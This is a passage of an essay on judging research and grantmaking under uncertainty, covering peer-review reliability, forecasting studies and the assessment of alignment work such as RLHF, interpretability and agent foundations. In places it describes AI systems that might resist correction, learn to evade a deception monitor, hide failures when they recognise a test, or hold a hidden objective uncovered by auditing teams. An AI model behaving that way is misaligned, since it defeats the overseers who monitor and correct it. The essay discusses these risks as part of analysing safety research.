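| --- | --- |
| 1–100 | 40 |
| 101–200 | 34 |
| 201–300 | 28 |
| 301–400 | 20 |
| 401–500 | 8 |

The funder backs the top 200, and 74 of them (37%) succeed. If it had picked 200 at random, only about 26% would have succeeded, so the reviewers helped a great deal. But an evaluator can observe only the first two rows. The difference between 40 and 34 successes could easily be chance, so she might conclude that the reviewers couldn't predict success at all.

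The correlation between scores and results can also be much weaker among the best-scored proposals than among all proposals. If scores and results both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.40 across all proposals, the correlation among the best-scored fifth is only 0.20. The share of variation in results that scores explain drops from 16% to 4%.

Fang and colleagues left out scores worse than 20, which reduced the standard deviation of the scores from about 10 to 5.6. This was reasonable, since they wanted to know whether reviewers can choose among strong applications. Their analysis does not show that reviewers are bad at rejecting weak ones, and Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can spot serious flaws.

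Restriction of range is probably not the whole explanation, however. The economists found that the relationship between scores and results was steepest among the very best scores, and Fang and colleagues likewise found that grants with a score of 2 or better received significantly more citations than the rest. Reviewers may be able to recognise a few outstanding proposals without being able to rank the many good ones below them. (Fang and colleagues suggest that the NIH could hold a lottery among the top 20%, but this would discard what reviewers know about those few.)

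### Two committees and the same papers

Reviewers' scores are unreliable if they depend heavily on who does the reviewing. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tested this in 2014 and 2021 by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. These reviewers had an easier task than NIH reviewers because they read finished papers that included the results.

Cortes and Lawrence, who organised the 2014 experiment, describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report the 2021 experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023).

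| | 2014 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| The same figure if both committees had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 50% | 50.6% |

The committees rejected most papers, so they were bound to agree on many rejections, and the 23% disagreement rate understates how much acceptance depended on the committee. Each committee rejected about half the papers the other accepted. They agreed even less about which papers deserved special prominence at the conference. In 2021 one committee picked 29 and the other 25, and only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that making the conference more selective would make its decisions more arbitrary.

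Some of the disagreement was over papers that the committees considered borderline. Counting those cases as agreement reduces the 2021 disagreement rate from 23.0% to 16.0%. But for 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous and reached opposite decisions.

Cortes and Lawrence estimate that about half of the variation in the 2014 scores reflected opinions particular to one reviewer, even after correcting for some reviewers being harsher than others. They also compared the scores with citations about seven years after the conference. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between score and the logarithm of citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could find, mostly in other conferences and journals, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had been cited more often than all but two of the accepted ones.

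They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones. Restriction of range explains some of this, because the accepted papers all had fairly high scores. If scores and the logarithm of citations follow bell curves, and the conference accepted the top quarter by score, then a correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers would imply one of about 0.15 among the accepted papers. The actual correlation among the accepted papers was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. The reviewers may well have been worse at judging strong papers, but the evidence for this is weaker than the gap between 0.22 and 0.05 suggests.

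Reviewers had also marked whether each paper might have a major impact, and among accepted papers this correlated weakly with citations, at 0.16. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews had a higher correlation, 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect this is because clearly written papers are easier to review and also attract more citations.

### Forecasting experiments in social science

Citations depend on fashion and reputation as well as on the work itself, so predicting the result of a single experiment is a cleaner test of foresight than predicting citations. For a paper published in 2018, the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academic experts to predict how hard people would work at a dull typing task under 15 conditions, including various payments and psychological incentives.

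The experts' average forecast was close to the actual results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Experts with more citations or a higher academic rank did no better than their colleagues. As a group, the experts predicted the amount of effort better than non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the conditions from least to most effective.

A funder might therefore learn more by averaging several independent forecasts than by asking one eminent scientist. But economists had studied payments and similar incentives for decades, and forecasts may be much less accurate when nobody has tried anything similar.

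### Which machine-learning ideas will work

Machine learning is a convenient field for testing forecasts because many experiments are quick and produce a numerical score. Language models can make such forecasts too, but the result may be in a model's training data, in which case a correct answer would only show memorization.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could pick the better of two competing methods from conference papers. Each pair had been compared on at least three benchmarks, or standard tests, and the better method was the one that had done better on most of them. The model, GPT-4.1, had training data up to June 1, 2024, so they used 1,585 test pairs in which at least one method appeared after that date. They also removed results from the descriptions and let the model search only for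 earlier papers. After further training on 6,000 older pairs, the system was right 77% of the time.

Without that training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. But they asked about each pair twice, in both orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that answered at random each time would score only 25%, so 52% may be better than chance.

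Human experts found the task hard. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers and had five of them judge each of 45 difficult pairs in language processing. The majority judgment was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). With so few pairs, the experts' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 63%. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, far less than a careful reviewer might spend on a large grant.

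Published papers leave out many of the ideas that failed, so Wen and colleagues also tried their system on 33 comparisons from unpublished projects. Nobody had put these projects online, so the model could not have read about them. The system was right on 21 of the 33 (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a much smaller model on a similar task and report 77.1% accuracy, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 (*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*). But they did not divide their main training and test sets by date, and the model could have seen the results during its original training because they came from public rankings. They removed names and years from the descriptions, which makes recall harder but not impossible. A separate test on newer papers from other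 fields is a better precaution.

Written proposals can also mislead reviewers about which ideas will work. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas from human experts or a language model. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), reviewers who saw only the proposals gave the model's ideas an average of 6.00 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 4.83. Once the experiments were done, the model's ideas averaged 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78, a difference that could be due to chance.

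Running new experiments is a stronger precaution against models remembering the answers. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had language models propose changes to programs for eight small machine-learning tasks, such as identifying dog breeds. They ran each change and asked five recent models to predict the new score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted the direction of the score change for 82% of the 269 usable proposals. Its predictions shared about half of their variation with the actual score changes (R² = 0.49), compared with an R² of 0.13 for the weakest model, Kimi K3.

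All five models underestimated large changes. But language models tend to overestimate effects in social science experiments, according to earlier research that Bansal and colleagues cite.

The 0.49 may overstate how well predictions would help in choosing between serious proposals. Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, so that the results would include many failures, which is the opposite of restriction of range. A researcher who considers only ideas that someone expects to work is choosing from a narrower range, so predictions would probably explain less of the variation. On the other hand, each idea was run only once, so some of the apparent error may have been chance variation in the experiments.

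Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured part of that chance variation. They wrote four machine-learning tasks, kept them private, and asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments on them. For each prediction, they gave the models the earlier experiments in the same project and their scores. To compare projects, they divided each error by the typical change in score from one experiment to the next. Predicting that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.608. They also repeated 24 experiments nine times each, and estimated from the differences between repeats that even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211.

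The best models had closed about half of the gap between those two figures. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of it by about October 2030. Jaffe and Sherburn did not ask people to make the same predictions, so this test can't show whether the models forecast better than experienced researchers. The experiments were small and had quick, clear scores. Predicting whether a four-year search will find a useful compound could be much harder.

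### What weak forecasts mean for judging decisions

If five specialists cannot predict which of two methods will work, a funder who chose the one that failed has not shown poor judgement. An evaluator could still criticise a funder for ignoring a serious flaw, since reviewers seem better at spotting serious flaws than at predicting which method will work.

Weak forecasts also make results more necessary as evidence. If the agency that employs Maria could tell from her proposals alone that there was an 80% chance she was a good selector, it would need to wait less for results than an agency whose reviewers could say only 50%. But the second agency would not learn more from any single project. One failure would lower its estimate from 50% to 49.5%, and the first agency's from 80% to 79.7%. An agency with poor reviewers therefore needs a longer record, ideally one that includes what the reviewers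 predicted.

All these tests compare forecasts with proxies, such as citations, patents or benchmark scores. Reviewers who predict citations well may know little about practical benefits, which Project Retrosight found to be uncorrelated with academic contributions. Conversely, a reviewer who has spent years on farms might be good at predicting which spray for wheat fungus farmers will buy, but not which paper on the fungus other scientists will cite.

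## Judging alignment research before its purpose can be tested

Alignment research is work to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Many alignment researchers worry mainly about future systems more capable than people, which might pursue goals nobody wanted and resist correction.

Nobody has yet built an AI system far more capable than people, so nobody can check whether today's alignment research would keep one safe. Funders and researchers still have to decide which work to support, and they do it largely by asking one another.

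### Agreement in place of testing

People call research good either because it works, as when a vaccine prevents a disease, or because people with good reputations expect it to work. So far, only the second reason is available for the most important aim of alignment research. An experiment may show that a technique makes a current chatbot more honest. That is a real result, but the claim that the technique will matter for a much more capable system is still a prediction.

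Agreement of this kind can reinforce itself. PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, gives more weight to a link from a page that many other pages link to. Similarly, researchers gain respect when respected people praise them, and their own praise then counts for more.

Suppose six of ten researchers work on and favour approach A, and the other four work on and favour approach B. They start with equal influence, so A has 60% of the support. In every later round, each researcher's influence is proportional to the support her approach had in the round before. A's share rises to 69%, then 77%, 84% and 88%, although nobody has run an experiment or changed her mind.

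Newcomers can't read everything, so they sensibly start with the famous researchers, which makes those researchers more prominent still. An unknown inventor with an odd idea for an aircraft could settle the argument by flying it, but an alignment researcher with an odd idea can't yet test it that way, so she has to persuade the people whose views she rejects.

But people can also check arguments for themselves. If a group of people multiply 67 by 23, most will get 1,541, and they can show their working to anyone who doesn't, so nobody has to defer to anyone else. Some researchers think alignment should work like this, with each person explaining why her research would help and others looking for hidden assumptions. They see heavy reliance on reputation as a sign that researchers have stopped doing this. Others reply that the arguments are too long and uncertain to settle like arithmetic.

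I think both sides are right about different steps. Anyone with the right training can check a proof or repeat an experiment. The hard step is usually the last one, using a result about today's systems to support a claim about systems that don't exist yet. Specialists have struggled even to predict which of two machine-learning methods will do better on a standard test.

Weak judgements are still useful if people make them separately. Suppose nine reviewers each have a 60% chance of being right about whether a line of research will help. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 73% of the time. If eight of them copy the most famous one, the panel will be right only 60% of the time, though an outsider would probably find its unanimous verdict more convincing.

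### Hidden failure

Research can also become popular and widely used without helping. Some people who advise newcomers to AI safety call this hidden failure, meaning that a project does no good, or does harm, and the people running it don't realise. They describe impact as a product:

impact = adoption × effectiveness

A team can gauge the adoption of its work fairly easily by counting users, citations and grants. No one can measure the work's effectiveness, which here means how much it reduces the risk of disaster when people use it.

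Suppose a team writes a program that reads an AI system's written reasoning and flags signs of deception. Three large companies install it, five hundred papers cite it, and its funder renews the grant. Then more capable systems learn to leave those signs out. The program can't detect deception in these systems, however many companies use it. If the companies relaxed other precautions because they trusted the program, it would have made things worse.

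An alignment project can fail because it tackles the wrong problem, offers the wrong solution or carries out a good solution badly. Businesses fail in these ways too, but their customers usually notice and stop paying, a warning that alignment researchers don't get. Experienced people can still often give specific reasons why a proposed project is unlikely to help, so the lack of a final test doesn't make all projects equally promising.

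### Not knowing whether an effort helps or harms

Holden Karnofsky, who started Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI safety, said on the *80,000 Hours* podcast that people with narrow aims could more reasonably expect odds of about 60 to 40 in favour of doing good. For people who hope to influence the whole future of AI, he thought the odds were worse than 51 to 49, though still slightly better than even. His reason was that people overestimate how reliably good their actions are, and keep finding considerations they had missed. Others have paraphrased his view as a 49% chance that he is making things worse. Karnofsky also called AI safety "a great cause to work in".

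These remarks are consistent if enough is at stake. Suppose a career in AI safety will either add 1,000 units of value or destroy 1,000, and the chance of the good result is 51%. The expected value is

0.51 × 1,000 − 0.49 × 1,000 = 20

which would be better than a career elsewhere that was certain to add 5. But the advantage is fragile. If the chance of the good result is 49%, the expected value is −20. If the chance is 51% but the possible harm is 1,050, the expected value is −4.5.

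An evaluator can't tell from experience which of two kinds of project succeeds slightly more often. To distinguish a 51% success rate from a 49% one with the usual statistical reliability, she would need about 9,800 projects of each kind. She would also need to know how each project turned out, and she doesn't know whether any of them succeeded at the final aim of alignment research.

### What researchers can score now

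But researchers can measure many kinds of misbehaviour in current systems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could reduce ten of them, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). The agents proposed training methods and data, tested them and used the results to improve them. They had to raise a model's scores on several safety benchmarks while largely preserving its general abilities.

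The main measure was "safety headroom" closed, the share of the gap between the original score and a perfect one that a method removed. Suppose a model is honest in 60% of test cases. A method that raises this to 94% closes 85% of the gap (34 / 40), and one that raises it to 68% closes 20%. For deception, Anthropic, whose model Claude served as the automated researcher, reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%.

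Anyone who tries many methods and keeps the best scorer will tend to pick a lucky one. If the scores of a hundred useless methods varied by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the best would typically look about five points better than doing nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the best methods on a benchmark that the agents had not used. They also tried the methods in long simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they still worked.

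This is much better evidence than agreement among experts, although the comparison with people is harder to interpret. The automated researchers improved their methods through repeated testing, so unless the human ideas went through as many rounds, part of the gap reflects the number of attempts. Chen and colleagues also found that starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results.

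The study covers failures that people can already recognise and measure. It can't show whether the same methods would prevent a failure nobody has thought of, or one that a system hides when it recognises a test. People can also still test and correct a model 4.7 times larger.

Tests can also miss rare failures. If a model passes 1,000 test cases without a mistake, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%. At ten million conversations a day, that would be 30,000 failures a day.

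The harm from each failure matters too. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models have become better aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. If failures became half as common and each did four times as much harm, the expected harm would double.

The scores also leave out any harm from the research itself. In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that making models better at alignment research is very similar to making them better at AI research in general. If so, the agents that reduced deception could also speed up the development of dangerous systems. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a response to Ngo, quotes his list of current strategies that he thinks repeat old mistakes. The list includes building automated alignment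 researchers. One of his main examples from the past is work on a training technique that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all adopted.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* says that this works pretty well for current models but probably won't for superhuman ones, because people won't be able to supervise them reliably. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, whose success drew a lot of money into AI. Critics therefore ask whether research meant to make AI safer mostly sped up its development.

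Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he gives his reasons for this work and says he still stands behind them. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human ratings. He expected simple RLHF to run into problems eventually, since people can't always tell whether an action is good. But he wanted to develop better methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge. These methods also depended on learning from expensive human judgements, so it made sense to show first that such learning was practical.

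That was a reasonable case to make in advance, and it was specific enough to be shown wrong. In the discussion below his essay, Christiano says he had expected debate and similar methods to start working on fairly small models, and was off by about two orders of magnitude. He thinks the strongest argument against the work's impact is that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches better suited to small models.

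Ngo is harsher about what followed. He writes that, to a first approximation, the better methods never came, and that Anthropic instead handed more and more of the checking to AI systems. Christiano believes that RLHF did help people begin work on harder problems, and that researchers learn more about its weaknesses by building such systems than by speculating.

#### How much did RLHF matter to ChatGPT?

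Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where Christiano published his essay, thinks RLHF accounted for most of ChatGPT's success. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had instead trained it on examples of good conversations. In his view, it became popular because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models already were.

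The evidence is weaker than either side might like:

- OpenAI had released one model trained to imitate highly rated answers and a later one trained with RLHF. Christiano saw real but modest differences between them. Another commenter found ChatGPT itself clearly better at conversation than the older model, but the newer models may have differed from it in other ways as well.
- Ngo points out that people preferred the answers of a small RLHF model to those of a version of GPT-3 with more than a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). This counts against Christiano only if the larger model had already learned from good examples, as Ngo says it had. The raters' preferences were also what the small model had learned to satisfy.
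- Microsoft's Bing chatbot, apparently trained without RLHF, gave erratic and hostile answers. Habryka took this as a sign that a successful product needed RLHF. But Microsoft may simply have trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that some earlier models without RLHF did not.

#### Would someone else have done it?

Christiano was confident that others would have developed RLHF once it became commercially important. His example was John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI whose team built ChatGPT. Habryka didn't find this convincing, because Schulman also cared about safety and might not have worked on RLHF if colleagues had warned him that it would speed up AI. Habryka wanted examples of teams developing RLHF that had no connection to Christiano's circle.

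DeepMind built a chatbot called Sparrow with RLHF, but according to Ngo, the project's leader, Geoffrey Irving, had earlier started the language-model team at OpenAI. Ngo argues that the people most likely to have developed RLHF instead were mainly other alignment researchers, who were telling themselves that someone else would do it anyway.

As with two teams that discover the same compound, the withdrawal of any one group might have changed nothing. But if the same argument would have persuaded all the groups to withdraw, it could have delayed the technique by years. Christiano's counterfactual impact could therefore be small even if alignment researchers as a group had a large impact.

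#### From billions of dollars to weeks

Habryka first estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as an extra $10 billion of investment in AI, which Christiano called unreasonable. But Habryka was using a broad definition of AI investment, with a yearly total of $200–500 billion, so he was claiming an increase of only 2–5%. Christiano said he could probably agree with that. They then compared estimates of how much sooner powerful AI would arrive.

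| Compared with a world in which... | Whose estimate | Powerful AI arrives sooner by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano did not work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI | Christiano | A few days |
| OpenAI did not release ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
| OpenAI did not release ChatGPT | Habryka | 8–16 weeks |

Christiano calls the first figure a wild guess. It comes from his estimate that he sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over four years, and 0.3% of four years is about four days. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, so his figures imply that RLHF brought powerful AI forward by at least four to eight weeks. These numbers are all estimates, but they suggest that Christiano and Habryka, who seemed to disagree completely, were only four to eight times apart on the effect of ChatGPT.

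They could also disagree about whether a few weeks matter. Christiano thinks that slowing AI down can backfire, because people will underestimate what it can do and progress will be more sudden when they catch up. Ngo objects that people have used this argument to defend speeding up almost every part of AI development. The argument is also nearly impossible to refute, since its supporters can always imagine a worse world in which progress was slower at first. I find Ngo's objection persuasive as a warning about motives, but it doesn't show that Christiano was wrong about RLHF.

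This history is even harder to judge because nobody sees the work that people decided not to do. One reply to Ngo says that in early 2023 ACS, a small research group, discussed ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write down their thoughts. The group saw the danger, so it published none of these ideas and worked on theory instead. It then struggled to keep staff and raise money, whereas a group that had published the ideas might have become famous.

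### Mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to understand how a neural network produces its answers by studying its internal workings. If it succeeded completely, people might be able to look for dangerous goals directly instead of inferring them from behaviour.

A single unit in a network is often hard to interpret because it responds to many unrelated things. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the first network's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a list of thousands or more. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to one recognisable idea, such as a particular city or an insult.

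In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful requests from a model's internal activity. On unfamiliar kinds of request, the autoencoders did worse than a linear probe, an older and much simpler method that learns from labelled examples to separate two categories. The team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders and later adopted what it called a pragmatic approach, with more emphasis on measurable tasks and on trying simple methods first.

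The failure doesn't show that working on sparse autoencoders was a mistake. They offered a possible solution to a serious obstacle, and early features seemed to correspond to recognisable ideas. But whether a feature is recognisable is only a proxy for whether it is useful. A fairer criticism is that the field might have compared sparse autoencoders with simple methods sooner.

Suppose 60 researchers plan to spend two years on a new method, and two of them could spend the first six months comparing it with a simple one, which would take one researcher-year. If there was a 25% chance that the comparison would persuade half of the researchers to switch to something better for the remaining 18 months, it would redirect about 11 researcher-years on average (0.25 × 30 × 1.5). Someone could make this estimate before knowing the result of the comparison.

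The DeepMind results also concern a task where people already know what they are looking for. A linear probe needs labelled examples of harmful requests, whereas a sparse autoencoder might reveal something nobody had thought to label. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's internal activity or its training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Sparse autoencoders helped the teams that were free to use them, but they weren't necessary, because another team succeeded by searching the training data.

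Sparse autoencoders are only one part of mechanistic interpretability, so the whole field can't be judged by their record. Ngo, who thinks little of most recent alignment work, praises the early research by Chris Olah's team at Anthropic, especially what it did before using sparse autoencoders. Some of the field would probably exist even if nobody worried about future AI, because companies and their customers want to know why products go wrong.

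### Agent foundations

Agent foundations uses mathematics and philosophy to study what it means for something to have goals, reason about itself and make decisions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, did much of the early work. Ngo recalls that in 2015 Nate Soares described MIRI's approach as asking what researchers still couldn't solve even if the challenge were far simpler.

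One result concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Suppose the players are computer programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. A theorem in logic implies that two such programs will find the proofs and cooperate, even though this looks circular because each program's choice depends on the other's.

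MIRI's case for such work depended on a forecast, shared by many of its researchers, that powerful AI built with ordinary machine learning would probably be infeasible to align. If that was true, looking for a deeper theory could be the better choice, even with a low chance of success, because improving existing methods would fail. In 2015 nobody could be sure how powerful AI would arrive, so the forecast was at least defensible.

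MIRI's plans for using the theory are harder to defend. For several years it hoped that a small team, perhaps its own, would build a safe and very powerful AI. Critics see this as a sign of poor strategic judgement. Defenders answer that MIRI planned to solve the theory first, so if it failed at that, it would never reach the dangerous step of building the AI. This is an advantage over projects that can do harm while failing.

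AI has since advanced mainly through larger neural networks, and Ngo accepts that this took no fundamentally new understanding of intelligence. It is not obvious that developers use agent foundations to make today's systems safe. One early contributor to the cooperation result now regards the subject as enjoyable mathematics and philosophy with little connection to the AI that companies are building. But Ngo thinks a better understanding of agents could still help people align neural networks, and he has taken up the subject himself.

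Ten years without an application may be only weak evidence that a theoretical field is useless. Suppose an evaluator gave the field a 10% chance of ever being useful, and useful theory has a 30% chance of finding a practical use within ten years. The lack of one would then lower her estimate only to about 7%. Many of the discoveries that TRACES identified were more than 20 years old when the innovations that relied on them appeared. But if very powerful AI arrives before the theory finds a use, the theory could be correct and still come too late.

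Few other people worked on agent foundations, so most of whatever value the work has probably would not exist without MIRI and its circle. But the lack of competitors is not evidence that the work is valuable, since people also avoid unproductive subjects.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million in 2017, compared with $30 million for OpenAI. Its staff said they limited the funding partly because MIRI's approach had won little support among AI researchers, which would make it less useful for attracting people to the field. Critics reply that most AI researchers did not yet take the danger from AI seriously, so their approval was a poor test of research on how to prevent it. A funder that relied on their approval would have favoured familiar methods whether or not those methods were likely to work.

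MIRI's greatest influence may have come from an introduction rather than from its mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, introduced the founders of DeepMind to the investor Peter Thiel, whose fund became one of DeepMind's first backers. If the introduction helped to start a race to build powerful AI, the harm could outweigh any good the theorems do. But it may have changed very little if DeepMind would have found the money elsewhere. The introduction is relevant to judging MIRI as an organisation, but not to judging whether agent foundations was a good subject to study.

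### Which failures deserve thanks

A safety researcher wrote a public post thanking people who had taken on ambitious problems and failed, or had not yet succeeded. He argued that jobs and funding favour less ambitious work, so these people had given up money and recognition. He included people whose work others could have seen at the time would lead nowhere, unless it was likely to do active harm.

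Another researcher replied that he wished the post had thanked people for work that was worth pursuing given what was known at the time. He included the work of the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research group. He thought mechanistic interpretability had probably been bad for AI safety overall, because the people working on it could have done something more useful. He wished they had adopted the pragmatic approach earlier.

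The reply is right that thanking everyone who failed creates a problem. Suppose ten projects each cost 10 and would be worth 1,000 if they succeeded. Five have a 5% chance of success and five have a 0.1% chance. Each of the first five has an expected value of 50, five times its cost, while each of the others has an expected value of 1, a tenth of its cost. Yet there is a 77% chance that all ten fail. If the field then praises all ten teams equally for their ambition, it gives the next team no reason to prefer the better kind of project.

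The post's author agreed that he had combined two groups: people who had given up money and prestige for work they believed in, whether or not it was ambitious, and people who had tried to solve fundamental problems. Nobody objected to thanking the first group, which is a judgement of character. Whether to thank the second depends on the expected value of their work, and the two researchers still disagreed about that. The author's examples of good ambitious bets included some interpretability research, the theory of deep learning and agent foundations. The other researcher appreciated that people had tried agent foundations, but he was not keen to encourage more of it now. These views are compatible because a sensible experiment can give people good reasons not to repeat it.

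Others questioned whether funders avoid ambitious work. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving could quickly think of about $40 million in grants over the previous year for mathematical research aimed at stronger safety guarantees. So there is money for this work, but the figure doesn't tell us how many good proposals went unfunded. Another participant thought only a few dozen people could seriously evaluate such proposals, and that they often had strong opinions and favourite directions.

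If so, asking which failed projects were good bets may only produce the opinions of the same few dozen people, who now also know the results. Ngo suggests that people making complicated decisions should publicly state the beliefs those decisions depend on, and acknowledge when events have disproved those beliefs or when they have changed their minds. Christiano's expectation that debate would work on small models was a belief of this kind. Critics could have held him to it years earlier if he had published it with a date and a model size.

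## Evaluation methods that guard against luck

Researchers who publish their beliefs with a date, as Ngo recommends, can't quietly revise them after the event. Funders can do the same by recording what they expect from each grant. They can also examine failures as carefully as successes, hide the results from the people who grade past decisions, and choose by lottery among proposals that nobody can rank. These methods address different errors, and each can fail in a different way.

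### Recording reasons and odds

The easiest safeguard is a short note, written when the funder makes a grant, that records the reasons for the grant, the main doubts and the estimated probability of success. The note protects against hindsight bias because an evaluator can look up the original estimate, but it does much less to prevent outcome bias.

A funder's recorded reasons for backing a project matter as well as the odds it gave. Suppose the wheat funder wrote that it backed the bacteria team because the soil of one valley seemed to protect wheat from the fungus. The team then finds its compound in a sample that a student collected elsewhere by mistake. The project has succeeded, but the funder was wrong about the valley. Without the written record, its staff might remember the success as proof that they understood the soil.

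A funder's written forecast is only useful if events could contradict it. "This could transform wheat farming" fits almost any result, whereas "a 10% chance that farmers use the compound on 100,000 hectares by 2030" does not. A funder could also cheat by writing down odds that are too low, so that every success looks like good judgement. Detecting this would take the results of many grants, and even those might not be enough.

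### Checking the whole portfolio

Suppose a funder makes forty grants and gives each a 10% chance of a hit. It expects four hits. Even if every forecast is right and the grants are independent, the chance of one hit or none is

0.9^40 + 40 × 0.1 × 0.9^39 ≈ 0.015 + 0.066 ≈ 8%

The table compares this funder with an overconfident one, whose grants really have a 5% chance each.

| Hits from forty grants | If the true chance is 10% | If the true chance is 5% |
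| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 or 1 | 8% | 40% |
| 2 or 3 | 34% | 46% |
| 4 or 5 | 37% | 12% |
| 6 or more | 21% | 1% |

One hit or none is about five times as likely if the funder was overconfident. An evaluator who began with even odds between the two rates should now put the probability of overconfidence at about 83%. Two or three hits would hardly change her initial estimate.

The check is much weaker if the grants depend on a common assumption. Suppose all forty projects need the government to approve a new kind of field trial, and approval has a 50% chance. If the government approves it, each project has a 20% chance of a hit, and otherwise none can succeed. Each grant still has a 10% chance overall, so the forecasts are correct, but the funder will get one hit or none about half the time. An AI safety funder whose grants all assume that future systems will resemble today's is in a similar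 position.

The funder gave all its grants the same odds, so passing the check doesn't show that it can tell its better grants from its worse ones. Different odds allow a sharper test. Suppose the funder gives twenty of the grants an 18% chance of becoming hits and the other twenty a 2% chance, and four grants become hits, all from the favoured twenty. If the forecasts are right, four hits will all fall in that group about 66% of the time. If grants in both groups have the same chance, this will happen only about 5% of the time.

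Forecasts of early results are easier to check. If each of the forty grants has an even chance of producing a working prototype within a year, the funder expects twenty prototypes and would get ten or fewer in only about one in 900 portfolios. By comparison, it would get half the expected number of hits or fewer about 22% of the time. But the early forecasts test how well the funder judges prototypes, which may differ from how well it judges what will eventually matter.

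### The Long-Term Future Fund

A later evaluator needs to know the reasoning that actually persuaded a grantmaker. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) explains 21 grants worth $875,150 from this charitable fund, which supports work on AI safety and other long-term risks. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, wrote that there were more publicly defensible arguments for some of his grants, but that he had tried to describe the reasoning that convinced him.

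One grant gave $30,000 to Alex Turner, then a PhD student working on impact measures, which define how much an AI system changes its surroundings so that developers can limit the change. A system built to make paperclips might then stop after a few thousand. Habryka thought research on impact measures was "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on the central problems of alignment. He recommended the grant anyway because he admired how Turner studied the mathematics in public, asked for criticism early and soon contributed new ideas. Researchers he trusted were also excited about the work, and he doubted that he would have recommended the grant, or at least such a large one, without their support.

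Given this record, critics can't accuse Habryka of overrating impact measures if they never help, and he can't claim he predicted their success if they turn out to be essential. A fair test of his reasons would be whether Turner went on to do good work on any subject, and whether the researchers Habryka trusted have usually been right. But Habryka gave no probability for this grant, and "very unlikely" could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand.

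Because the doubts were published, Turner could also respond to them. He asked other researchers to explain their pessimism and listed possible reasons himself. The problem might be too hard, for example, or developers in a race might leave out a safety measure that slowed their systems down.

The write-ups had weaknesses too. The manager most enthusiastic about a grant usually wrote its summary, so a colleague's objections could go unrecorded. For three grants of $30,000 for theoretical research, the fund said in advance that MIRI researchers would assess the quality of the work. This is a good precaution, because a disappointed funder can't look for more lenient judges later. But these judges were not fully independent, because a MIRI researcher had recommended one of the three grants and MIRI received $50,000 in the same round.

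Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, investigated the outcomes of the grants from this round and the one before, at least two years after the fund made them. He judged each grant by whether it had achieved the purpose stated in its write-up or something similarly valuable.

| Result | Grants | Money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As expected | 5 | $147,250 |
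| Less well than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

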